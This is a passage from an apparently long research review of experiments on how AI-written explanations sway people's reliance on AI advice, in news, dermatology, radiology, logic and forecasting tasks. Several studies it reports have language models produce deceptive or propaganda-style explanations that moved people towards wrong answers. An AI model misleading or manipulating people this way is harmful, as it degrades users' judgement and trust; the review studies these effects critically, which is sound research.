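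Letting a stranger go first is also a favour with no right answer, whereas a screener who accepts a wrong recommendation makes a mistake. Experiments with AI systems therefore provide better evidence, although the early ones were also small. In Eiband, Buschek and colleagues' *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), people used a prototype that recommended food and gave a real explanation, a placebo or none. Eiband and colleagues reported similar trust with placebos and real explanations, but they had only 30 participants in three groups, too few to show that the two kinds of explanation work equally well.

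In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) measured how well 189 people learned to choose the best age for Americans to start claiming Social Security pensions. After each practice answer, participants saw the best age. A third also read a placebo explanation, for example that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". Another third read a useful explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. In a later test without help, people were off by an average of 2.9 years if they had read no explanations, 3.1 years if they had read placebos and 2.5 years if they had read useful explanations. Yet those who had read placebos were about as satisfied with the AI assistant as those who had read useful explanations.

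The chess experiment had a similar outcome. People were about as satisfied with "This move is the most advantageous" as with "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", but they learned less from the first. People weren't significantly more satisfied with placebos than with no explanation in either experiment, which counts against the idea that they welcome any reason at all. The experiments can't show whether placebos make people accept wrong advice, because the assistant's answers were always right.

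Results conflict on whether placebo explanations make people more likely to accept AI advice. Shymanski and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pias and colleagues in which placebos strongly raised agreement with an AI classifier. But Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, which asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI system's advice when it gave "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but unfaithful, than when it gave none. In Nourani, Kabir and colleagues' *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), people underestimated the accuracy of an image classifier when its explanations made little sense to them.

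The source of the text may matter too. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu in which placebos raised trust when people thought a human had provided them, but not when they thought a machine had. If that finding holds, even a solid result from the photocopier experiment might not carry over to AI systems.

Some of the conflict may come from differences between the placebos. A sentence that only restates the recommendation gives the reader nothing to check or object to, whereas some details in a mismatched explanation will be wrong for the case. A screener who reads that an application names no clinic, and then finds one on page two, has learned that the system is unreliable and should accept its advice less often. The mismatched explanation therefore contains information, although not the kind the researchers wanted to remove. Restatements are usually shorter and vaguer than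 real explanations, so a real explanation may have more effect simply because it is longer or more detailed. Using both kinds of placebo would help, as would asking participants afterwards whether the text fitted the case.

### A mismatched-explanation test on language models

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues' *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used language models as participants instead of people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 made all 2,730 judgments. In one experiment, they read forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use and estimated how far off each forecast was. They always saw the input data, SHAP scores for each input and figures on the forecasting system's past accuracy. In some cases they also read a narrative explanation, either of that forecast or of a different week's.

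On a scale from 1 to 5, the models' average confidence was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right narrative and 3.90 with the wrong one. Their estimates were correct in 45, 48 and 46 per cent of cases respectively, and these differences were not significant. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that adding text raised confidence, whatever its content.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak even for language models. The rise in confidence with mismatched narratives narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .051). The difference between right and wrong narratives was not significant either (p = .12), but this doesn't show that they had the same effect. It is also unclear whether the models detected the mismatch. A person who noticed it would have good reason to become less confident.

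### The same facts without the prose

Researchers can test the effect of prose by giving one group a paragraph and another group the same facts in a table or chart. Lukassen and colleagues did a version of this with their language models. Adding SHAP scores and accuracy figures to the input data raised average confidence from 3.33 to 3.81. Adding a narrative that restated them raised it only to 3.92, which was not a significant further increase (p = .62). Most of the increase therefore came from the scores and accuracy figures. The researchers never showed a narrative without its underlying data, because the narrative would have conveyed much of that data and made the comparison unfair.

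A table or chart is a fair control only if participants can read it. A loan officer who doesn't understand SHAP scores may learn nothing from a chart of them but a lot from a paragraph. If the officer accepts more recommendations with the paragraph, the cause could be better understanding. The control should also contain only the facts in the paragraph. A narrative usually picks out the few most important inputs, while a SHAP chart may show all of them, so a difference in acceptance could come from which inputs were shown.

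Researchers therefore need to test comprehension as well as acceptance. Marusich and colleagues report that Martens and colleagues (2025), who developed XAIStories, tested both. General users found the stories more convincing than the SHAP results alone in 93 per cent of cases. In objective tests, they also tended to understand the model's reasoning much better. But the stories didn't affect how often people's own decisions agreed with the model's.

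This is evidence that narratives can inform people without making them more compliant. It also shows that how convincing people find a text can be a poor guide to its effect on their decisions. However, the overall rate of agreement would also stay the same if agreement rose for correct answers and fell equally for wrong ones.

### The same facts in stronger wording

Marusich and colleagues tested tone by asking GPT-4o to explain the same predictions in different styles. Their 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than $108,000 a year. Each participant saw a table of facts about the student or person, along with GPT-4o's prediction. A quarter saw nothing else, while the rest also read an explanation. To produce the different explanations, the researchers changed only the final instruction in the prompt. They requested an explanation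 with no specified style, one in "a persuasive style" or, at the most extreme, one in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style".

The researchers predicted that as the wording became more persuasive, people would follow the AI more often and their accuracy would fall. People did follow it significantly more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone (p = .03). The moderately persuasive style had a similar but weaker effect that was not quite significant, and the extreme style did not raise reliance further. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = .44).

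Analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance suggests why accuracy didn't improve. With explanations, people followed both correct and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for the wrong ones. If that result holds up, the explanations made people more willing to accept predictions without helping them tell good ones from bad. People also took longest to decide after reading the extreme explanations. In one of them, the student was "destined to pass" and any other view was "a baseless attack". Perhaps the exaggeration made people suspicious.

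Strong language was therefore not needed to raise reliance. But the experiment can't show why the neutral text worked, because it had no placebo group. The explanation might have drawn attention to facts that people had overlooked in the table, or its mere presence might have reassured them. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they could keep checking the AI's accuracy, which many real users can't do. This feedback may have limited the effect of the persuasive styles.

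The facts changed along with the wording. In the sample texts about one student, the neutral version left out the parents' education. The moderately persuasive version presented it as a disadvantage the student was overcoming ("despite having parents with only high school education"), and the extreme version presented it as a sign that the family valued education. In the income task, the neutral explanation of one prediction didn't mention the woman's race, while the moderately persuasive version listed being white as a possible advantage. Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme style was not a pure test of persuasiveness.

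Researchers could control the content better by settling on a list of facts before anyone writes the explanations. A writer or a language model would then turn the list into each style, and someone who didn't know the purpose of the study would list the claims in every version. The researchers would discard versions whose lists differed. Even then, some words would affect both tone and content. Calling a missing clinic "fatal" is more forceful than calling it "a gap", but it also makes a stronger claim about how much the clinic matters.

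Tone can be useful evidence of accuracy if a system's wording is more confident when its answers are more often right. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, the prompt set the tone regardless of whether the prediction was right, so participants could not use the tone to judge accuracy. Researchers testing a real system should first check whether its confident explanations accompany correct answers more often than its hesitant ones do.

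### Length

Length alone may make an explanation more convincing. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they saw the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

Text length complicates any test of tone. Marusich and colleagues cite work by Pauli and colleagues showing that asking a language model for a more or less persuasive style can considerably change the length of its text. Limiting the length can make the text less persuasive. Researchers who let length vary can't separate its effect from that of tone, but forcing every text to the same length may weaken the style they want to test. In Marusich and colleagues' own texts, average word counts were fairly similar across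 styles, so length probably doesn't explain their results.

A better design would vary length and tone separately. Each participant would read a short neutral, long neutral, short forceful or long forceful text, all with the same facts. Lengthening the text would still be difficult, because extra reasons would add information, while repetition and padding could irritate readers. Researchers could ask readers to rate how repetitive each text is, and check that the long texts contain no claims missing from the short ones.

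### Misleading reasons in the same form

Another approach is to keep the form of an explanation the same but make its conclusion wrong. In Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues' *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), 589 people rated how true 20 news headlines seemed, from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, sometimes wrongly, and participants could revise their answer. Some people saw only the labels, and others also read a short explanation. To create the explanations, the researchers gave GPT-3 a headline and had it continue the phrase "This is true because" or "This is false because". They found no significant differences between honest and deceptive explanations in word count, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

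Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Both groups saw wrong labels, so these additional effects came from the explanations.

But the explanations contained claims as well as fluent wording. In one example from Danry and colleagues, a chatbot defends the false claim that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. It names real steps in vaccine production and wrongly blames them for large emissions. A reader who can't check this may reasonably find the headline more believable, because the claims would support it if they were true. The experiment therefore shows that false reasons can do harm, but not that people respond to wording that merely sounds like a reason.

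The researchers also compared logically valid explanations, whose claims would prove the label right if true, with invalid ones, whose claims would not. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid. The difference was not significant for true headlines. At least some readers seem to have noticed whether the reasons supported the conclusion, because validity would have made no difference if people responded only to the presence of a reason.

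Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. This result is weaker because they had not planned the analysis in advance and they measured persuasion by how far people's ratings moved on a five-point scale. Someone who first rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but down three after a deceptive one. If people's first ratings tended to be right, deceptive explanations had more room to change them.

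A similar problem affects the finding that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were more likely to believe false headlines with deceptive explanations. Participants rated their knowledge after reading the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable.

### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose people accept 60 per cent of wrong recommendations with a plain explanation, and researchers want to know whether a more fluent one raises this to 65 per cent. For a hospital whose system makes 10,000 wrong recommendations a year, that would mean 500 more accepted errors. A standard formula gives the number of wrong recommendations that each group needs to see:

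n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 0.60 and 0.65, the part in square brackets is 0.24 + 0.2275 = 0.4675. Multiplying this by 7.84 and dividing by 0.05² gives about 1,470 decisions per group.

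If an AI system is right in three-quarters of cases, a participant who sees 16 recommendations will see four wrong ones, and each group will need about 370 people. Researchers could instead show each person more wrong recommendations, but participants might notice that the system is unreliable and become more sceptical of all its recommendations.

The formula also assumes that every decision is independent, but someone who accepts one wrong recommendation is more likely to accept another. Researchers therefore multiply the number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of wrong recommendations per person and r is the correlation between one person's decisions. With four wrong recommendations and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.3 and each group needs about 480 people. With a correlation of 0.2, each group needs about 590.

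Researchers need enough different cases to show that the result doesn't depend on a few of them. If every participant sees the same four wrong recommendations, one unusually convincing explanation can produce most of the effect, however many participants there are.

Many experiments fall well short of these numbers. Marusich and colleagues had 40 people in each group, and each person made 20 decisions. Combining the two tasks gives 80 people for each style of explanation. GPT-4o was wrong in roughly 30 per cent of cases, so each style had about 450 decisions on wrong predictions. Even if all those decisions were independent, the experiment would have had a good chance of detecting a rise from a 60 per cent acceptance rate only if it was about nine points or more. It could easily have missed a difference of five points between neutral and extreme wording.

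A non-significant result in a study of this size rules out only large effects. To show that wording makes little difference, researchers have to choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. Shymanski and colleagues did this for satisfaction with the AI assistant in the pension experiment, using a limit of half a point on a seven-point scale. Using the same method to show that acceptance of wrong advice differs by less than five percentage points between two explanations would require about 1,640 independent decisions per group, assuming no real difference and that people accept about 60 per cent of the wrong advice.

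The same caution applies to the results from language models. In Lukassen and colleagues' experiment on forecast errors, the odds of a correct judgment with the narrative were 0.83 times the odds with the data alone. The confidence interval ran from 0.47 to 1.48, so the narrative could have halved the odds or raised them by almost half. The experiment found no benefit from narratives but was too imprecise to rule one out.

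Researchers can use fewer participants if they record stated probabilities as well as decisions, since a change from 60 to 70 per cent certainty may leave the decision the same. Each participant could also see both kinds of explanation on different cases, which removes much of the variation between people from the comparison, but reading one kind may change how people respond to the other.

### Language models as substitutes for participants

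Language models can make thousands of judgments at little cost, so researchers have begun to ask whether they can stand in for people in studies. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley's *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tested this with 14 models, using versions of five studies that other researchers had run with people. The studies covered different uses of explanations, such as helping people decide when to rely on AI advice and persuading them to watch a film. Across models and studies, the average rank correlation between how models and people ranked each study's conditions was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

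That figure is encouraging but easy to overrate. Three of the five studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions have six possible orders, so a random order would match the human one exactly one time in six and correlate positively with it half the time. In the study of reliance on AI advice, all 14 models had a positive correlation, but they were trained on similar text, so they aren't 14 independent tests. In the study of people using explanations to improve a model, two recent Claude models had negative correlations.

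Small differences between wordings are particularly difficult for a language model to rank. Kenny and colleagues show that a model will always rank two explanations correctly if its errors for the two differ by less than the real gap between them. Suppose people accept 60 per cent of wrong recommendations with plain wording and 65 per cent with warm wording. If a model overestimates acceptance by 20 points for plain wording and by 12 for warm wording, its estimates will be 80 and 77 per cent, which reverses the order. Collecting more answers from the model would not correct this, because the error comes from the model's tendencies rather than from chance.

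None of the five studies varied only the wording of an explanation. Kenny and colleagues found that rankings were most reliable when the explanations differed in structure and had very different effects on people. They recommend using language models to complement human studies rather than replace them. They caution that repeated answers from one model don't necessarily reproduce the variety in a human population, such as differences in expertise and attention.

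Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent text would affect people more strongly than it affected their language models. But a busy reader may skip a paragraph that a model processes in full, in which case its fluency would have no effect.

The clearest effect in their study appeared when the researchers corrupted the input data for 60 forecasts and asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as simulated participants, whether each forecast was reliable. The models flagged 30 per cent of the corrupted forecasts as unreliable without a narrative but only 15 per cent with one, which the researchers describe as false reassurance. The narratives also raised the share of sound forecasts that the models called reliable, from 95 to 98 per cent. On these figures, d' stays at about 1.1 while c falls from −1.1 to −1.6, so the models became more likely to trust any forecast but no worse at telling sound ones from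 corrupted ones. That gives researchers a specific prediction to test on people, but it doesn't show that people would respond in the same way.

Language models may be more useful for preparing an experiment than for simulating its participants. They could list the claims in two versions of an explanation so that researchers can check whether the facts match before recruiting anyone. Researchers can verify such a list against the texts, but they need data from real participants to check a simulated decision.

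## Correct and wrong advice among lay users and professionals

Recent experiments have given people explanations written by language models and recorded separately how they responded to correct and wrong advice. With a written explanation, lay people judging photographs of moles followed more of both the correct and the wrong advice. Students answering logic questions also followed more correct advice, but they corrected more of the wrong advice. Doctors' results fell between those of the two groups.

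### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (a harmless mole). *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026. Each participant judged 12 images twice, with and without an AI system's help, in an order that varied between participants. The AI was right about ten images and wrong about two.

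One group saw only the AI's verdict and its stated confidence. Each of the other groups also got a heat map, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that processes images. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no AI help.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
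| Verdict only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more a format helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions, and also the best average. Compared with the verdict alone, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the two effects balance when

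4.8 × p = 6.5 × (1 − p)

which gives a p of about 0.58. An AI that is right more than 58 per cent of the time therefore produces a higher average with written explanations than without them, provided that people respond to it as they did in this experiment.

By a similar calculation, the AI has to be right about 61 per cent of the time with written explanations, or 63 per cent with the verdict alone, before people do better with it than on their own. So for these participants, any AI accurate enough to be worth consulting would also give better average results with explanations, and someone who checked only the average would miss the errors that explanations add.

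In 1,000 cases with the experiment's mix of right and wrong advice, written explanations would produce about 40 more correct answers where the AI was right and 11 more errors where it was wrong. The explanations would leave people worse off if each added error did more than about 3.7 times as much harm as each added correct answer did good. The average also gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm, and most of the improvement from AI help came on harmless moles.

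The formats did not differ significantly in their overall effect on accuracy. However, when the AI was wrong rather than right, accuracy dropped significantly more among people with written explanations than among people with only the verdict (p = .035).

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in Zewe's MIT News report, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that a wrong model hurts performance more than a right one helps it. The figures in the table show the same, but partly because participants were right about 70 per cent of the time without help, which left more room to get worse than to improve. If that rate held for every kind of image, they already agreed with most of the right advice and disagreed with most of the wrong advice. Written explanations would then have turned a net 44 per cent of disagreements with right advice into agreement, and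 a net 30 per cent of disagreements with wrong advice. For the verdict alone, the figures would be 28 and 21 per cent. In both groups, then, people were more willing to move towards right answers than towards wrong ones.

The same assumption allows an estimate of how well people told right advice from wrong, measured by d'. With only two possible answers, people's accuracy when the AI is right equals the share of right advice they accept, and their error rate when it is wrong equals the share of wrong advice they accept. By this estimate, people accepted 78 per cent of right advice with the verdict alone and 83 per cent with written explanations. They accepted 45 and 51 per cent of wrong advice, respectively. d' is then 0.91 for the verdict alone and 0.92 with explanations, while c, which is lower when people accept advice more readily, falls from −0.33 to −0.50. The images that fooled the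 AI may also have been harder for people, but the two values of d' stay within about 0.03 of each other even if people's unaided accuracy on those images was only 50 per cent. The explanations seem to have made people more willing to accept advice without making them better at judging it.

People with written explanations were right about 77 per cent of the time, whereas someone who always followed the AI would have been right 83 per cent of the time. On average they still followed the AI too little, so the extra acceptance helped them, although they could not have known from the explanation that it would.

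Some evidence suggests that something other than the content of the explanations convinced people. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and for how much it could support a diagnosis. When the AI was right, written explanations had an advantage over the other formats, which was more noticeable among explanations that the dermatologists rated poorly. In that group, written explanations beat heat maps by about 12 points and similar images by about 9. However, the dermatologists agreed only moderately with one another, and a lay person may still learn more from a poor paragraph than from a poor heat map.

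The written explanations tended to apply real diagnostic criteria to faint or ambiguous features, and rarely included invented symptoms. In one case, the AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the explanation was based on a mismatch between the mole's two halves. Asymmetry is one of the signs that doctors look for in melanoma. A lay person can see that a mole is slightly lopsided but doesn't know how lopsided a harmless mole can be, so the explanation didn't help them judge whether the asymmetry mattered.

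Xu and colleagues attribute the effect to a fluent story being easy to follow. Their experiment can't confirm this, because it had no placebo group and no plainer version of the same text. They acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. People may have responded to that tone, to the medical criteria or simply to the presence of a paragraph.

### Physicians on a harder task

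The same researchers gave a different task to 153 primary care physicians, who had six years of experience on average. Each physician saw 12 images of skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI covered 34 conditions, and its first diagnosis was right in about 79 per cent of the cases shown.

On their own, the physicians put the right diagnosis first 11.5 per cent of the time, and AI help raised this by 21.5 points. The AI's verdict without an explanation helped most, with a gain of 25.8 points, and written explanations helped least, with a gain of 17.7. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation, but the 8.1-point gap between these two conditions was not statistically significant (p = .268). The true effect of adding a written explanation could be anything from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 4.

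Wrong AI advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whatever its format. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own training and resisted the errors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department at Columbia University (DBMI), calls this expertise a "firewall".

The accuracy figures are weak evidence that the physicians resisted wrong advice, though. They were so rarely right on their own that wrong advice could do little to lower their accuracy. Suppose a physician mistakes pityriasis rosea, a common rash, for eczema, then switches to Lyme disease because the AI proposes it. The AI has persuaded the physician of a wrong diagnosis, but accuracy stays the same because the first answer was also wrong. Lay people chose between only two answers, so every switch to wrong advice turned a correct answer into an error.

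To separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was right. Deference was more common among students than physicians, and among people who knew less about skin disease. But this measure doesn't distinguish people who were persuaded by the AI from people who didn't know the right diagnosis. A student who rejects the AI's wrong diagnoses but replaces them with other wrong ones still counts as deferential. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5 per cent of the time would miss all of the two or three cases with wrong advice about three times in four.

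The same problem affects a finding about lay people. Without help, those classed as deferential were right 65.8 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for the rest. The researchers infer that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but less able participants were more likely to misjudge both of the images the AI got wrong, whether or not its advice influenced them.

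The physicians' confidence is better evidence that they used the explanations critically. Without AI help, the correlation between their confidence and accuracy was close to zero (0.08). With written explanations it was 0.49, a significant difference. The improvement held even when the AI was wrong, whereas the other formats made the relationship worse. Among lay people, written explanations weakened the relationship when the AI was wrong. So written explanations may have helped physicians notice which of their diagnoses might be wrong, even though they didn't help them diagnose more accurately.

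A high correlation doesn't show that physicians are strictly calibrated, since they could be 30 points too confident throughout and still be most confident when they were right. But knowing which diagnoses are doubtful is useful, because a physician can then order a test or refer the patient to a dermatologist. An experiment that records only the final diagnosis wouldn't measure this benefit.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

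An experiment with radiologists gave a more favourable result for explanations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 radiologists in the United States, who had nearly 14 years of medical experience on average. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case included a short patient description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses in their own words.

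A control group worked without AI. The other three groups saw advice from GPT-4 in different formats:

- The standard output gave one diagnosis in about 63 words, with no explanation, a very brief one or a paraphrase of the case.
- The differential diagnosis listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each, in about 209 words.
- The step-by-step explanation gave one diagnosis and the findings that led to it, in about 189 words.

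Radiologists who received step-by-step explanations were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group and 7.2 points more often than the group that received the standard output (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Radiologists were right 5.0 points more often than the control group with the standard output and 2.5 points more often with the differential diagnosis, but neither difference was statistically significant.

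Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct its errors. The table shows how often the radiologists followed the AI's diagnosis, depending on whether the diagnosis and the explanation were right.

| Format | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
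|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Differential diagnosis | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists given step-by-step explanations overrode 69.6 per cent of the wrong diagnoses, while those given the standard output overrode 75.0 or 69.4 per cent, depending on the explanation. The step-by-step explanations didn't help radiologists catch more errors than the standard output did. They seem helpful only when compared with the differential diagnosis, with which radiologists overrode 36.7 or 20.0 per cent of wrong first choices.

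The step-by-step group gained mainly by following more of the right advice, especially where the diagnosis was right but the explanation was flawed. They followed 94.0 per cent of those diagnoses, compared with 81.2 per cent in the standard group, which makes it doubtful that they were evaluating the reasoning closely. Still, they accepted more right advice without accepting more wrong advice, so they discriminated better between the two. This differs from the result with the moles. The evidence for it is weak, because GPT-4 made only four or five wrong diagnoses in each of these two formats, and the wrong diagnoses weren't necessarily the same ones.

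The formats also differed in how accurate the advice was. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases (80 per cent) when asked to explain step by step and in 15 (75 per cent) when simply asked for a diagnosis. Radiologists followed right advice about 90 per cent of the time. They overrode wrong advice at most 75 per cent of the time, and some of those who did so probably gave another wrong diagnosis. Replacing one wrong piece of advice with a right one would therefore raise their accuracy on that case by between 15 and 90 points, or by between about 1 and 4.5 points over all 20 cases. Better advice could therefore explain anything from a small part to more than half of the 7.2-point gain.

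The researchers tried to remove this confound in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right, and the step-by-step format still had an advantage over the standard output (p = .016). Second, they analysed only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. In these, accuracy was 94.0 per cent with step-by-step explanations, 89.6 per cent with the standard output and 95.8 per cent with the differential diagnosis, and the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. The researchers point out that this second analysis leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference. However, it is the only one of the two in which every group received equally good advice.

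Length is another possible cause, since the step-by-step explanations were three times as long as the standard output. Adjusting for the length of the advice, the length of the radiologists' answers and the time they took shrank the advantage over the standard output from 7.2 to 2.5 points. This adjustment may overcorrect, because including reasons makes advice longer and slower to read.

GPT-4 on its own was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so, as in the used-car experiment, some of the 12.2-point gain over working alone could come simply from agreeing with the AI more often. The radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful.

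### Sources and visible contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people in the United States eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. With each question, participants saw an answer presented as coming from an AI system called Theta. The researchers had written these answers in advance with the help of ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Each answer was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once, so the AI was right half the time and always agreeing with it was no better than guessing. Participants never learned which answers were right.

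The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, using the same wording whether the answer was right or wrong. The first two columns below show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta, and the measures of discrimination and readiness to accept follow from these rates.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
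|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative d' values mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to match what participants already believed.

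Explanations alone raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong ones by 4.6. The rise was smaller for wrong answers partly because people already accepted so many of them. The bell-curve measures showed the same pattern as with the moles. The fall of 0.25 in c was larger than its margin of error of about 0.16, while the rise of 0.17 in d' was well within its margin of about 0.3.

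Participants also rated how well Theta justified its answers, on a scale from 1 to 7. When answers came without sources, explanations of right answers scored 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers scored 5.51. People evidently couldn't tell from the text which answers were well justified. Explanations made participants more confident in their own answers, whether Theta was right or wrong, and far less interested in asking a follow-up question. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65.3 per cent wanted to ask a follow-up question if there was no explanation, compared with 27.6 per cent if there was one.

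Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.0. People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d') rose by 0.48, while their overall tendency to accept answers (c) changed little. With both sources and explanations, people accepted more right answers and more wrong ones than with sources alone. Adding an explanation would therefore improve average accuracy only if the AI was right more than about 57 per cent of the time, which is close to the threshold for the moles.

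Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent of those who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5 per cent of those who had none. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference. These sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, whereas the links chatbots supply often aren't. A false or broken link might make a wrong answer more credible to the many readers who never open it.

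Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts the share at roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. So at least some people read the explanations closely enough to catch a mistake, which they couldn't have done with a bare answer. However, the researchers had not planned the contradictions, and the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Participants also still accepted most of the answers that the accompanying text refuted, although checking them required no special knowledge.

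### Logic questions

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found the strongest benefit from written explanations. The study gave 80 university students in science and engineering ten multiple-choice questions, each with four options, from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which asks test-takers to analyse short arguments. The AI was right on six questions and wrong on four. One group of 20 students saw only the AI's answer. The other groups also saw either an explanation from ChatGPT-5, one by human experts, or the probability that ChatGPT-5 gave to each option.

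Students accepted 62.5 per cent of correct advice when they saw only the AI's answer, and 89.2 per cent when they also saw ChatGPT-5's explanations. The share of wrong advice from which they recovered, meaning that they rejected it and picked the correct answer, rose from 27.5 to 47.5 per cent. Expert explanations brought smaller improvements, to 68.3 per cent acceptance of correct advice and 36.2 per cent recovery. Compared with the answer alone, showing probabilities lowered acceptance of correct advice to 55.0 per cent but raised recovery to 35.0 per cent. The probabilities were a poor guide because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high ones to its wrong answers.

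Students with ChatGPT-5's explanations got 72.5 per cent of the questions right, up from 48.5 per cent with the AI's answer alone. Someone who always followed the AI would have got 60 per cent, so greater willingness to follow it can't explain the result. The students must have learned something from the explanations that helped them tell right advice from wrong.

The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to write one or two sentences on each of the four choices, describing what the choice said and how it related to the argument, and showed participants the unedited result. A participant who doubted the AI's answer could therefore also read about the correct one. In the mole experiment, by contrast, the explanation was a paragraph defending a single verdict.

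The experiment was small. The 20-point rise in recovery is the difference between 22 and 38 successful corrections out of 80 in each group, all on the same four questions. Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for recovery and overall accuracy, so it isn't clear whether they tested the difference in recovery separately. The 24-point difference in accuracy is large enough to take seriously, though about two-thirds of it comes from students accepting more of the right advice.

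The same team obtained less encouraging results with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: on their own, after seeing the AI's answer and after seeing an explanation, which was either written or a heat map. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent but barely changed their confidence, which went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a scale from 1 to 5. The explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 without improving their accuracy, which was 48.8 per cent.

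In a second puzzle experiment, with 100 students, those who saw written explanations accepted correct advice in 84.2 per cent of cases and recovered from wrong advice in 16.2 per cent, the lowest recovery rate of any group. Students who saw probabilities instead of explanations recovered in 37.5 per cent of cases. This comparison is unreliable because the groups solved different sets of puzzles and received answers from different AI models.

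### Expertise, checkable reasons and the task

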